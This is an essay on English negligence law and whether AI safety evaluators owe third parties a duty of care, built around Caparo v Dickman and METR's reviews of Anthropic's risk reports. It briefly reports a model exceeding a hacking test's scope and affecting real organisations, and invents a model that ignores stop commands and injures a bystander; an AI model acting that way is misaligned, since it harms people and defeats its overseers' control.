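# Caparo v Dickman and AI evaluators: who can sue over a careless AI safety report

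## AI evaluators, the people who rely on them, and the duty of care

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI system, or examines the safety practices of the company that built it, and reports what it finds. That company, the developer, usually pays for the work or provides the access it requires. Many of the report's readers are outside the developer, including investors deciding whether to buy its shares, businesses deciding whether to use its model in their own products (deployers), officials, journalists and rival companies. If the evaluator is careless and the report is wrong, some of these readers may lose money, and people who never saw the report may get hurt.

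Most people who rely on an AI evaluator's report have no contract with the evaluator. Lawyers call them third parties, and courts have long disagreed about when a third party can recover money from a careless professional. The best-known English case on this question is *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditor, the accountant who examines its accounts and gives an opinion on them, owed no duty of care to a takeover bidder who had relied on those accounts. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI evaluator has the same protection.

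### Who evaluates AI systems, and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents and is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them for evaluations and its own research. The UK government's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator's finances matter to a potential claimant because a judgment against one with neither money nor insurance is worth very little.

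Commercial firms evaluate AI systems for a fee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Company auditors are in the same awkward position, because the companies they audit pay them.

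Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and publishes reports. In August 2026 it described a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in which it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. An evaluator can therefore do harm through the test itself, before anyone has relied on a report. Someone harmed in that way has a different complaint from a reader misled by a report, and the comparison with *Caparo* concerns the misled reader.

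Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives one reason developers let outsiders in. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the material privately and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. Since October 2026, a METR team has had access much like an employee's.

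The public relies on the evaluator because it cannot check for itself. METR says it publishes "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions", a group that seems to include everyone. A court could treat this statement as evidence that evaluators invite reliance, or as a reason to worry about the number of possible claimants.

### What a report contains: METR and Anthropic

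METR (2026) is a short report on how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The summary appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model, so readers see the evaluator's words in the developer's own publication.

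METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a fuller example. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models pose no more than a certain level of a particular risk. METR then gives an opinion on that argument, much as an auditor examines accounts prepared by a company's directors. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the drafts both with and without redactions. For the second, in March 2026, it received five passages that the public version left out (METR, 2026).

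The third, in May 2026, is the most instructive for a lawyer. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields. Most of Anthropic's usual tests could no longer settle the question because the models had reached the top scores, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

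METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises that survey. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who chose it might have put the probability at one in a thousand or at nearly one in two. Five of the 16 participants did not choose it at first. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly said so. METR also thought the survey's title and framing might encourage staff to understate what the model could do. It objected, too, that a model unable to replace researchers altogether might still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

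METR disclosed the limits of its work. Anthropic had shown it an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR did not look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

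METR (2026) would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low based only on the evidence in the original risk report. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations supported it and because the public had been using the model without any report of it automating a key field. Someone who skimmed the review might think METR had found Anthropic's case convincing, which is close to the opposite of what METR wrote. The opinion also covered only one kind of risk and no model stronger than Opus 4.6. An investor who took it to mean that Anthropic was a safe company would have been relying on something METR never stated.

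Anthropic could veto publication of the May review and redact sensitive information from it, but did neither. It had the same rights over the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and made minor changes after the company commented, but their conclusions stayed the same. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did make redactions for the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most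 informative. METR could tell readers about these redactions and publish its main conclusions freely, but readers had to take much of the assessment on trust.

### Negligence in outline

A developer that is unhappy with its evaluator can sue on their contract, which sets out what the evaluator promised to do and commonly caps what it must pay if it fails. A third party has no such promise to enforce unless the contract gives it one. (A 1999 English statute lets an outsider enforce a term meant for the outsider's benefit, but the parties can exclude the statute, and in commercial contracts they often do.) Otherwise, the third party must sue in negligence, which is part of tort, the branch of law that imposes duties on people whether or not they have agreed to them.

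A claimant in negligence has to establish four things.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed this claimant a legal obligation to take reasonable care against this kind of harm.
2. **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of a reasonably competent person doing that work.
3. **Causation.** The claimant would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had taken proper care.
4. **Loss.** The claimant suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, and the damage was not too remote from the careless act.

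The other three elements of negligence matter only if the evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care. Without that duty, the claimant recovers nothing, however badly the evaluator did its work.

Breach is harder to establish against an AI evaluator than against an auditor, who works to published standards. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR staff member Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. METR has also been wary of being called an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, says that nobody should think of METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. An evaluator who chose one defensible method over another and turned out to be wrong may well not have been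 negligent. But some mistakes are careless under any method, such as testing the wrong version of a model or copying down the wrong result.

A claim that looks strong can also fail on causation. An investor who would have bought the shares anyway has lost nothing because of the report, and a deployer who never opened it will struggle to show that it made any difference.

### Why financial loss is harder to recover

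Whether a claimant can recover a loss caused by carelessness depends partly on the kind of loss. Suppose a contractor carelessly cuts a power cable and stops production at a nearby factory. If the power cut ruins goods on the production line, the factory can normally recover their value, because the contractor has damaged its property. It normally cannot recover the profit on goods it would have made while the power was off. That lost profit is pure economic loss, which means financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

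The most common reason for the distinction is that physical damage, unlike financial damage, tends to have a natural limit. A falling crane hits only the people underneath it, but a careless statement on a website can reach any number of people, for years, and each of them can risk any sum by relying on it. Lawyers call this indeterminate liability, because nobody can know in advance how much will be owed, for how long, or to how many claimants. Some financial losses are also partly transfers. If an investor pays too much for shares, the seller receives the excess, whereas nobody receives a matching gain when a pedestrian breaks a leg.

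Another argument is that people can protect their money by contract, by paying for their own advice or demanding a warranty from the seller, while a pedestrian can't protect himself against injury in these ways. I find this less persuasive for AI evaluation than for most professional work.

Even an outsider that can afford its own examination of a frontier model's inner workings cannot commission one unless the developer gives the examiner access. A large investor may have the bargaining power to insist on a warranty, but a small business that uses the model on standard terms almost certainly does not.

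For these reasons, English courts require more than foreseeable loss before they find a duty of care in a case of negligent misstatement, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who relies on it. The claimant must also show a close enough relationship with the speaker, which lawyers call proximity. When the defendant's own careless act injures someone, foreseeable harm is usually enough. A case in which the defendant only vouched for a machine that someone else operated does not fit neatly into either category.

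### An invented example

A developer pays an evaluator £300,000 to test a model that can operate software and machinery. The evaluator reports that the model reliably stops when a human operator tells it to. This is false, and the evaluator should have known, because its staff ran the stopping tests on an older version of the model without noticing. The developer publishes the report on its website.

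An investor reads the report, buys £50m of the developer's shares and loses heavily when the fault becomes known. A delivery company, the deployer, also reads it and puts the model in charge of ordering stock and steering its pavement robots. One night the model keeps ordering after staff tell it to stop, which costs the company £3m. A few weeks later a robot also fails to stop when told to, knocks down a bystander who has never heard of the evaluator, and breaks their leg.

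The investor, the deployer and the bystander might all prefer to sue the developer, but the developer may be insolvent by then, or its terms of service may exclude the deployer's claim, and the evaluator may carry insurance. Only the developer has a contract with the evaluator. Assume the claimants can prove that the evaluator was careless. Assume also that if the report had been accurate, the investor would not have bought the shares and the deployer would not have used the model. The investor and the deployer have suffered pure economic loss, and the bystander has suffered a physical injury. The deployer's loss is ten times the evaluator's fee, and the investor's stake is more than 160 times the fee. Which of the three, if any, can sue the evaluator?

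## What Caparo v Dickman decided and how courts read it now

### The takeover of Fidelity

Fidelity plc made and sold electrical equipment, and its shares traded on the London Stock Exchange. Its profit for the year to March 1984 fell far short of the forecast, and its share price dropped from 143p on 1 March to 63p by the beginning of June. The accountancy firm Touche Ross audited that year's accounts, which showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3m. Fidelity sent the accounts to its shareholders on 12 June.

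Caparo Industries, another public company, had started buying Fidelity shares a few days earlier. It bought 100,000 on 8 June and 50,000 on 12 June, and by 6 July it held 29.9% of the company. In September it bid for the rest, first at 120p a share and then at 125p. By late October it had 91.8%, and it then bought out the remaining shareholders compulsorily.

Lord Bridge set out Caparo's allegations in the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo claimed that Fidelity's accounts had overvalued its stock and allowed too little for after-sales credits, so that the £1.3m profit should have been a loss of over £400,000. It said it would have paid less or made no bid if it had known this. In 1985 Caparo sued two of Fidelity's directors, Steven and Robert Dickman, for fraud, and the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence. The case is named after the directors, but the appeals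 concerned only the auditors.

### Assumed facts and three results

None of the three courts decided whether Touche Ross had been careless. Before any trial, a judge ordered a hearing to decide, as a preliminary issue, whether Touche Ross would have owed Caparo a duty of care if Caparo proved the facts it alleged. If not, the claim against the auditors would fail and there would be no need to examine the accounts.

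The judges therefore had to assume that the audit was careless. They also had to assume that Touche Ross knew, or would have known if it had thought about it, that Fidelity was vulnerable to a takeover and that a bidder would probably rely on the accounts. But Lord Oliver pointed out that they could not assume the audit had any purpose beyond the one set by statute, and this limit proved very important.

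Caparo argued that the auditors owed it a duty both as a potential investor and as an existing shareholder in Fidelity.

| Court | Duty to Caparo as a potential investor? | Duty to Caparo as a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|
| High Court | No | No |
| Court of Appeal | No (unanimous) | Yes (by two to one) |
| House of Lords | No | No |

The auditors won even though the judges assumed that they had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable. An AI evaluator that relied on the case would therefore still have a defence even if it conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had tested the wrong version of a model and that investors were certain to read its report.

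### Candler and Hedley Byrne

For about seventy years after an 1893 decision, English courts refused to hold professionals liable for careless statements to people with whom they had no contract. This could be harsh. In *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), a company's accountants showed its accounts to a man they knew was thinking of investing, and discussed them with him. He invested £2,000. The accounts were misleading and he lost the money, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim.

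Lord Justice Denning dissented, and his dissent later became the law. He would have imposed a duty of care on people whose occupation is to examine accounts "and other things" and to write reports on which people other than their clients rely. AI evaluators fit that description about as well as accountants do. These professionals would owe the duty to their client, to anyone they showed the report to themselves, and to anyone they knew the client would show it to in order to persuade that person to act. They would not owe it to strangers who received the report from the client without the professionals' knowledge.

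Denning also limited the duty to the transaction the professional had in mind. The investor in *Candler* put in £2,000 and, after two months with the company, another £200. Denning would have let him recover only the £2,000, because the accountants knew he needed the accounts for his original decision and had no later one in mind.

The House of Lords approved this dissent in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). A bank gave a favourable reference for one of its customers but said it accepted no responsibility. An advertising firm relied on the reference and gave the customer credit, and the customer defaulted. The disclaimer protected the bank, but the judges accepted that without it the bank would have been liable. The bank didn't know the advertising firm's name, only that somebody was about to place advertising contracts for the customer and wanted to know whether it was safe to extend credit.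 So an evaluator can owe a duty to a reader whose name it doesn't know, if it knows what sort of reader to expect and what that reader will use the report for.

### A known reader or general circulation

Lord Bridge looked for what the successful claims had in common. These included *Smith v Eric Bush*, a recent claim by a house buyer against a surveyor. In each case, the defendant knew what transaction the claimant was considering, that the advice would reach the claimant, directly or through someone else, and that the claimant would very probably rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead.

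He thought the position "entirely different" when someone puts a statement into general circulation and strangers use it for purposes its maker had no particular reason to expect. He objected that a wide duty would create indeterminate liability, borrowing a famous phrase from the American case *Ultramares*. He also objected, in a point lawyers quote less often, that such a duty would let anyone help themselves to the benefit of an expert's skill.

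That objection applies less strongly to a non-profit evaluator than to an auditor. An evaluator that publishes its findings for the public's benefit wants strangers to use its expertise, so they are hardly taking something it meant to keep for its client. But because its readership is so wide, indeterminate liability is at least as serious a worry for it as for an auditor.

Lord Bridge concluded that a claimant must show that the defendant knew the statement would reach the claimant, either individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or kind of transaction. The claimant must also show that the defendant knew the claimant would be very likely to rely on the statement in deciding whether to enter into that transaction. His example was a prospectus, in which a company invites people to buy its shares. A prospectus may have thousands of readers,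 but they are all deciding whether to buy the shares on offer.

Lord Oliver reached much the same place by asking what *Hedley Byrne* had actually decided. He said that the necessary relationship between an adviser and a recipient typically exists when:

1. the recipient requires the advice for a purpose, specific or general, and the adviser knows of that purpose when giving it;
2. the adviser knows that the advice will reach the recipient, by name or as a member of an ascertainable class, for use for that purpose;
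3. the adviser knows that the recipient is likely to act on the advice for that purpose without independent inquiry; and
4. the recipient does so and suffers a loss.

An adviser "knows" something here if a reasonable person in the same position would have worked it out. Lord Oliver added that the conditions were neither conclusive nor exclusive, so a court may find a duty when a condition is missing, or reject a duty when all are present. He was considering only economic loss suffered by someone who had acted on the advice. Where careless words lead directly to physical injury, he thought the foreseeability of harm might by itself establish the necessary relationship.

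On the assumed facts, Touche Ross could expect a bidder to rely on the accounts, and Caparo had relied on them and lost money. Caparo's difficulty was that the audit's purpose was not to help anyone decide whether to buy Fidelity.

### What the audit was for

Shareholders own a public company, but the directors run it. Once a year the directors have to account for themselves at a general meeting, where the shareholders can question them, vote on their pay and remove them. Lord Oliver thought the law required companies to have their accounts audited in order to protect them against undetected errors and wrongdoing, and to give shareholders reliable information for supervising the directors.

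In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bingham had thought that Parliament also wanted to give people the confidence to invest in companies, by enabling existing and prospective shareholders to make informed decisions. Some evidence supported him. The law required companies to file their audited accounts where anyone could inspect them, and Lord Oliver accepted that it entitled some people to copies, such as lenders holding the company's debentures, who were unlikely to need them for a shareholders' meeting. But Lord Oliver still found it hard to believe that Parliament had been thinking of investors in the market.

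This was a judgement about a statute's purpose, and reasonable judges disagreed about it. The answer mattered because Lord Oliver accepted that if the very purpose of providing information is to guide investment decisions, it is "not difficult" to conclude that the duty covers investment losses.

Most AI evaluations are not done under a statute, so a court would have to look for their purpose elsewhere, such as in the contract between the evaluator and the developer, the report, or the evaluator's account of its own work. METR's stated aim of helping the public, governments and companies make informed decisions would give a claimant a better argument about purpose than Caparo had, but it would do little to show that METR had any particular reader or transaction in mind.

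### Why a highly probable bid was not enough

During the hearing, Caparo's lawyers asked to amend their claim to say it was "highly probable" that a bidder would rely on the accounts, a point that had persuaded the majority in a New Zealand case, *Scott Group*. Lord Bridge was willing to assume this was true, but said it did not help their case.

He was unwilling to make an auditor's duty depend on how attractive a company's shares were to investors. If a probable takeover created a duty to bidders, a probable loan would create a duty to lenders, and nearly every company borrows money at some point. Lord Oliver saw no logical difference between a bidder buying the whole company and an investor buying a few shares. The bidder has more to lose, but the small investor may be more likely to trust the accounts without further inquiry. If Caparo could sue, so could everyone else who had bought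 Fidelity shares in reliance on the accounts.

Caparo's lawyers argued that claims would not be unlimited, because few people would ever be able to sue over any one set of accounts, each claim would be limited to the fall in the value of the shares, and accounts soon go out of date. They added that without a duty to bidders, auditors who approved over-optimistic accounts would normally face no liability at all. This was Caparo's best practical argument, but it was more convincing about a single takeover bid than about the whole stock market, and the judges could find no good way to allow one and exclude the other. Lord Oliver feared that professionals would face a limitless and uninsurable risk. Lord Bridge said that Parliament would have to create any duty owed by auditors to everyone who might foreseeably rely on their work.

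Caparo might have had a stronger claim if it had commissioned its own report. Lord Roskill thought that a court might readily find a duty where a would-be investor commissions a report and its author knows that the investor will use it to decide whether to buy. Lord Oliver expressly left open the case of accounts audited specifically for submission to a potential investor. Under *Caparo*, an AI evaluator does not owe a duty merely because it is nearly certain that some business will read its published report before adopting a model. It may owe one if it knows that the developer wants the report to show to a particular customer.

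### Why Caparo's own shares did not help

The Court of Appeal's majority had good reasons for treating shareholders differently from the public. Auditors address their report to the shareholders, and the company sends each of them a copy. The money that pays for the audit might otherwise go to them as dividends. Bingham thought the relationship between auditors and shareholders was very close to a contract, and Lord Oliver accepted that the argument had force.

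The Law Lords rejected it because a duty of care always relates to a particular kind of loss. Lord Bridge said that a court must decide both whether an auditor owed someone a duty and what kind of loss the auditor had to protect that person from, which lawyers call the scope of the duty. Shareholders have a collective interest in the proper running of their company. If an auditor carelessly fails to notice that a director is stealing, the company loses the money and can sue.

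Lord Bridge was prepared to assume that an auditor might also owe each shareholder a duty to protect the value of the shares he already held. But a shareholder who buys more shares enters a separate transaction, in which he is in the same position as any other buyer.

Lord Oliver took an example from O'Connor, who dissented in the Court of Appeal. A shareholder reads the accounts, buys more shares at too high a price, and shows the accounts to a friend who owns no shares and who also overpays for some. Both rely on the same document for the same purpose and suffer the same loss, but under the Court of Appeal's ruling only the shareholder could recover it. The ruling would have divided Caparo's own purchases just as arbitrarily, between those it made before it first appeared on Fidelity's register of shareholders and those it made afterwards.

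The scope of a duty could defeat a claim against an AI evaluator even where the duty plainly exists. Suppose an evaluator carelessly assures a hospital that a model will not leak patient records, knowing that the hospital will rely on this when deciding whether to install the model. The hospital installs it and, impressed, also buys shares in the developer. If the model then leaks records and the shares fall, the evaluator may well be liable for the cost of dealing with the leak, but not necessarily for the loss on the shares.

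### The supposed three-stage test

Lawyers have often summarised *Caparo* as a three-stage test for every negligence claim. Under this test, a duty exists if the harm was foreseeable, the parties were in a relationship of proximity, and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Touche Ross's barrister did open his argument in those terms, and Lord Bridge mentioned all three elements in one sentence.

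In his next sentence, though, Lord Bridge said that proximity and fairness were too imprecise to work as practical tests. They were "little more than convenient labels" for the features of situations in which the courts had found a duty. He preferred to develop the law gradually, by analogy with those situations. Lord Oliver suspected that the three requirements were usually aspects of the same thing, and compared the search for a single formula to chasing a will-o'-the-wisp.

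In *Anns v Merton* (1978), Lord Wilberforce suggested that foreseeable harm should create a presumption in favour of a duty, which the defendant could rebut with reasons of policy. Claims for economic loss multiplied, and judges spent the next decade trying to contain them. The House of Lords in *Caparo* was trying to get away from this universal test, so it would have been odd for the judges to invent another.

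Many judges nevertheless read the case that way until the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Elizabeth Robinson was walking in Huddersfield when police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer beside her, and the men collided with her and fell on her. The Court of Appeal said that the "*Caparo* test" applied to all negligence claims, and that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty on the police.

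Lord Reed called this view of *Caparo* "mistaken". Where earlier cases have settled whether a duty exists, a court should follow them and not ask again whether the result is fair. It needs to go further only in a new kind of case, by looking for the closest analogies and then weighing the reasons for and against a duty. Mrs Robinson's claim was not a new kind of case, because the principles governing careless physical injury were already well established.

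Lord Reed's examples of settled questions included an earlier judge's remark that company auditors are not liable to people proposing to invest. An investor who sues an auditor over an ordinary statutory audit therefore cannot avoid *Caparo* by arguing that the result is unjust. In the same remark, the earlier judge described auditors as liable to shareholders, which needs to be read with care because Lord Bridge expected the company to bring the claim.

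An investor who sues an AI evaluator has more room to argue, because no earlier case deals with AI evaluators. A court would have to decide which existing case is most similar. A published review of a developer's safety claims is much like an audit, while a report that the developer commissions to show one customer is more like the accounts in *Candler*. The evaluator will argue that it is like an auditor, and the investor will point to differences, such as the lack of a statutory purpose. If the court decides that the case is a new one, both sides can also argue about what would be fair.

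### Assumption of responsibility and reasonable reliance

The judges in *Hedley Byrne* had referred to a "voluntary assumption of responsibility" by the person who makes a statement. In *Caparo*, Lord Oliver said that the phrase was no guide to when a court would treat someone as having assumed responsibility. Lord Roskill had similar difficulties with it, and Lord Bridge thought that the case did not depend on it.

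Courts have since made the phrase central to the law again. In the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), a lender had security over several commercial units owned by a borrower. The borrower was selling one unit, and the lender agreed to release it in return for repayment of part of the loan. The borrower's solicitor, Ms Steel, then wrongly told the lender by email that the borrower was repaying the whole loan, and asked it to release every unit. The lender did so without checking its file. The borrower later went into liquidation, and the lender sued Ms Steel and her firm.

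Nobody disputed that Ms Steel had been grossly careless. The Scottish trial judge held that she owed the lender no duty, an appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. *Hidden Clients* (Mulcahy and Tan, 2024), a paper for a Commercial Court seminar, explains the reasoning. Lord Wilson described assumption of responsibility as the foundation of liability for negligent misstatement. To decide whether there had been one, he asked whether it was reasonable for the claimant to rely on the statement and whether the defendant should have foreseen that the claimant would do so. The lender could not reasonably rely on someone else's description of its own agreement when it could have found the correct terms in its own records.

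"Voluntary" is a misleading word here, because a defendant does not have to announce that it accepts liability, or even think about the matter. Mulcahy and Tan explain that a professional assumes responsibility for a task, and the law then attaches the duty. In another 2018 case, about a bank reference given for a gambler at the Playboy Club, Lord Sumption said that a defendant assumes responsibility to an identifiable person or group, whether or not it knows their names, and never to the world at large. Bird & Bird's *Bank references* connects this with *Caparo*, and the two approaches will usually lead to the same answer.

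*McClean v Thornhill* (2023) shows how demanding the requirement of reasonable reliance can be. Andrew Thornhill, a leading tax barrister, wrote favourable opinions on three tax avoidance schemes for the company promoting them. He let the promoter name him in its sales documents and give his opinions to prospective investors who asked for them, and he included no disclaimer. The tax authority later refused the tax reliefs, and the investors sued him.

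The investors lost at trial and again in the Court of Appeal. The promoter aimed the schemes at wealthy, sophisticated people with their own financial advisers. Its documents told investors to consult their own tax advisers, and investors had to confirm that they had relied only on their own advice. Lady Justice Carr accepted that several facts supported a duty, including the comfort investors would take from an expert's approval, but these did not outweigh the terms on which they had invested. A developer that shows an evaluator's report to investors could protect the evaluator with similar terms, even if the report has no disclaimer.

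A reader of an AI safety report can more easily argue than the lender in *Steel* that it was reasonable to rely on an expert's statement without checking it. The lender had the truth in its own files, whereas most outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation without the developer's help. But being unable to check a report does not make it reasonable to rely on it for something it did not cover. METR's May 2026 review set out what METR had not examined, and a reader who ignored those passages would have difficulty with Lord Wilson's first question.

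### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on AI harms

The closest thing to official guidance on AI and English negligence law is a Legal Statement, released in July 2026, on liability for non-deliberate AI harms under English private law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, coordinated it. The statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive.

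The taskforce thinks that existing law can deal with most of these harms. According to *AI liability*, a summary by another law firm, A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses. Where no contract applies, it considers negligence the most likely basis for a claim. It also expects judges to develop the law by analogy with earlier cases, the method that Lord Bridge recommended and Lord Reed reaffirmed.

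The developer of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe a duty of care to people the tool could harm if the developer knew or should have known that errors were likely and that radiologists would struggle to spot them. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman adds in its own comments that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

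The taskforce does not appear to have proposed any special AI rule for misstatement, which usually causes only financial loss. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which describes the draft, says that claims for negligent misrepresentation will probably depend on whether a legal person assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it, which are the questions from *Steel*.

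Much of the taskforce's discussion of false statements concerns chatbots. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so a claimant must show that a person or company made or adopted the statement. The taskforce thinks a court would normally attribute the statement to the business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, not to the developer of the underlying model. An evaluator's report doesn't raise this difficulty because the evaluator wrote it and put its name to it. The taskforce also suggests that a company which disclaims a chatbot's answers may still make implied representations about how the tool was developed or tested. A deployer misled about testing might therefore have a claim against the company that supplied the tool, as well as any claim against the evaluator.

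Neither A&O Shearman nor Mishcon de Reya reports anything about evaluators or certifiers. A&O Shearman's account of the AI supply chain lists data providers, model developers, application developers and users. The taskforce does say that a professional who uses an AI system without proper checks is likely to be in breach of duty, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. Businesses therefore have a reason to read evaluators' reports, but an evaluator could also argue that a business should not have relied on the report alone.

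### A checklist for claims against AI evaluators

These questions summarise the points that decided the English cases. They are a guide to the arguments, and a claimant does not need a favourable answer to every one.

1. What kind of loss did the claimant suffer? The restrictive rules in *Caparo* concern pure economic loss, and a claim for physical injury starts from different cases.
2. Have the courts already settled this kind of case? If not, which decided case is the closest?
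3. Why did the evaluator produce the report, and what did it know at the time about the use that others would make of it?
4. Did the evaluator know, or should it have known, that the report would reach this claimant or an identifiable group to which the claimant belonged?
5. Did it know, or should it have known, what transaction or type of transaction the claimant would use the report to decide on?
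6. Was it reasonable for the claimant to rely on the report without further inquiry, and should the evaluator have foreseen that the claimant would?
7. Did the evaluator, or whoever passed on the report, disclaim responsibility or tell readers to take their own advice?
8. Was this loss of a kind that the evaluator had a duty to prevent?

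## Investors who rely on a safety report

The investor in the invented example bought £50m of shares after reading on the developer's website that the model reliably stopped when told. This investor looks more like Caparo than anyone else who might sue an evaluator, since both bought shares because of a published document that an expert had prepared for another purpose.

### A report on a website

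The nearest decided case is *Caparo*. The evaluator knew the report would go online and could guess that investors would read it. But it did not know about this investor or any particular sale of shares, and the group of people who might buy shares in the developer includes nearly everyone with savings. Touche Ross, the auditor in *Caparo*, was in much the same position and owed Caparo no duty of care.

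The investor could not have repeated the stopping tests, but that hardly explains why anyone would use them to judge whether the shares were worth £100. A court would probably dismiss the claim even if the report carried no disclaimer.

An evaluator's report can come out shortly before a sale of shares, as happened with Anthropic's stock market flotation. Anthropic filed its registration statement, which US law requires before a public sale of shares, on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). METR published its two reports on automated research at the company on 5 November. Anthropic began marketing the shares on 10 November and priced 980 million of them at $83 each on 18 November, or about $81bn in all.

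METR could easily have predicted that prospective shareholders would read its safety reports. If it had made a careless mistake in one, someone who bought shares at $83 in reliance on the mistake would face the same difficulty as Caparo under English law.

### Safety findings and the share price

An evaluator can also argue, as Touche Ross could not, that investors have no way to calculate a share price from a stopping test as they can from the figures in a company's accounts. If Fidelity's profit should have been a loss, it is clear why a bidder would have offered less. In its May review, by contrast, METR gave an opinion on whether Anthropic had properly supported a claim about catastrophic risk, which it could have done without knowing Anthropic's revenue.

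A finding that is bad news for the public can be good news for shareholders. In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because fast, automated research may be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If METR had carelessly underestimated the speed-up, it would have falsely reassured a reader worried about safety and might have put off an investor looking for growth. An evaluator may not know whether its findings will raise or lower the share price, so it is hard to see its role as protecting the value of shares.

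The investor can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that safety affects a developer's value, since unsafe models can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and trouble with regulators. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about dangers to its shareholders and said little about dangers to everyone else. But the link between safety and value mainly shows that investors' reliance is foreseeable, and foreseeability was not enough in *Caparo*. In *Bathurst*, an Australian court did hold a credit rating agency liable to investors, but a credit rating is an opinion on the same risk that the investor is paying to take on.

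### A report for a funding round

Suppose the developer tells the evaluator that it is raising money from six investment funds and wants a report on the stopping tests to put in the data room, the online folder of documents that prospective investors may inspect. The evaluator knows who will read the report, what they are deciding and why the tests matter to them. Its position is close to that of the accountants in *Candler*, and unless the terms provide otherwise, it may well owe the funds a duty of care.

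The claim is even stronger if the report fixes the price. In *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray* (1993), a buyer had agreed to buy a company at a price that depended on its audited accounts, and the auditors knew this. The Court of Appeal let the claim over that purchase go ahead, but rejected the claim over further shares that the buyer acquired under a supplemental agreement. According to the headnote, the court applied both *Caparo* and *Morgan Crucible*, a takeover case discussed below.

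AI companies already raise money in stages that depend on results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30bn of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If investors agreed to release £20m once an evaluator confirmed that a model passed its stopping tests, and the evaluator knew of this agreement, the evaluator could hardly deny knowing what the report was for.

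The duty would not cover every use of the report. In *Al Nakib Investments v Longcroft* (1990), decided soon after *Caparo*, a prospectus had offered new shares to a company's shareholders. One shareholder accepted the offer, later bought more shares on the stock market, and sued the directors over both purchases. The judge struck out the claim over the market purchases because the directors had issued the prospectus to persuade shareholders to accept the offer, not to guide later trading. A fund that invests in the developer's round and then buys more shares from a departing employee would face the same objection to a claim over the second purchase. So would a new fund that receives the old report a year later, in a funding round the evaluator does not know about.

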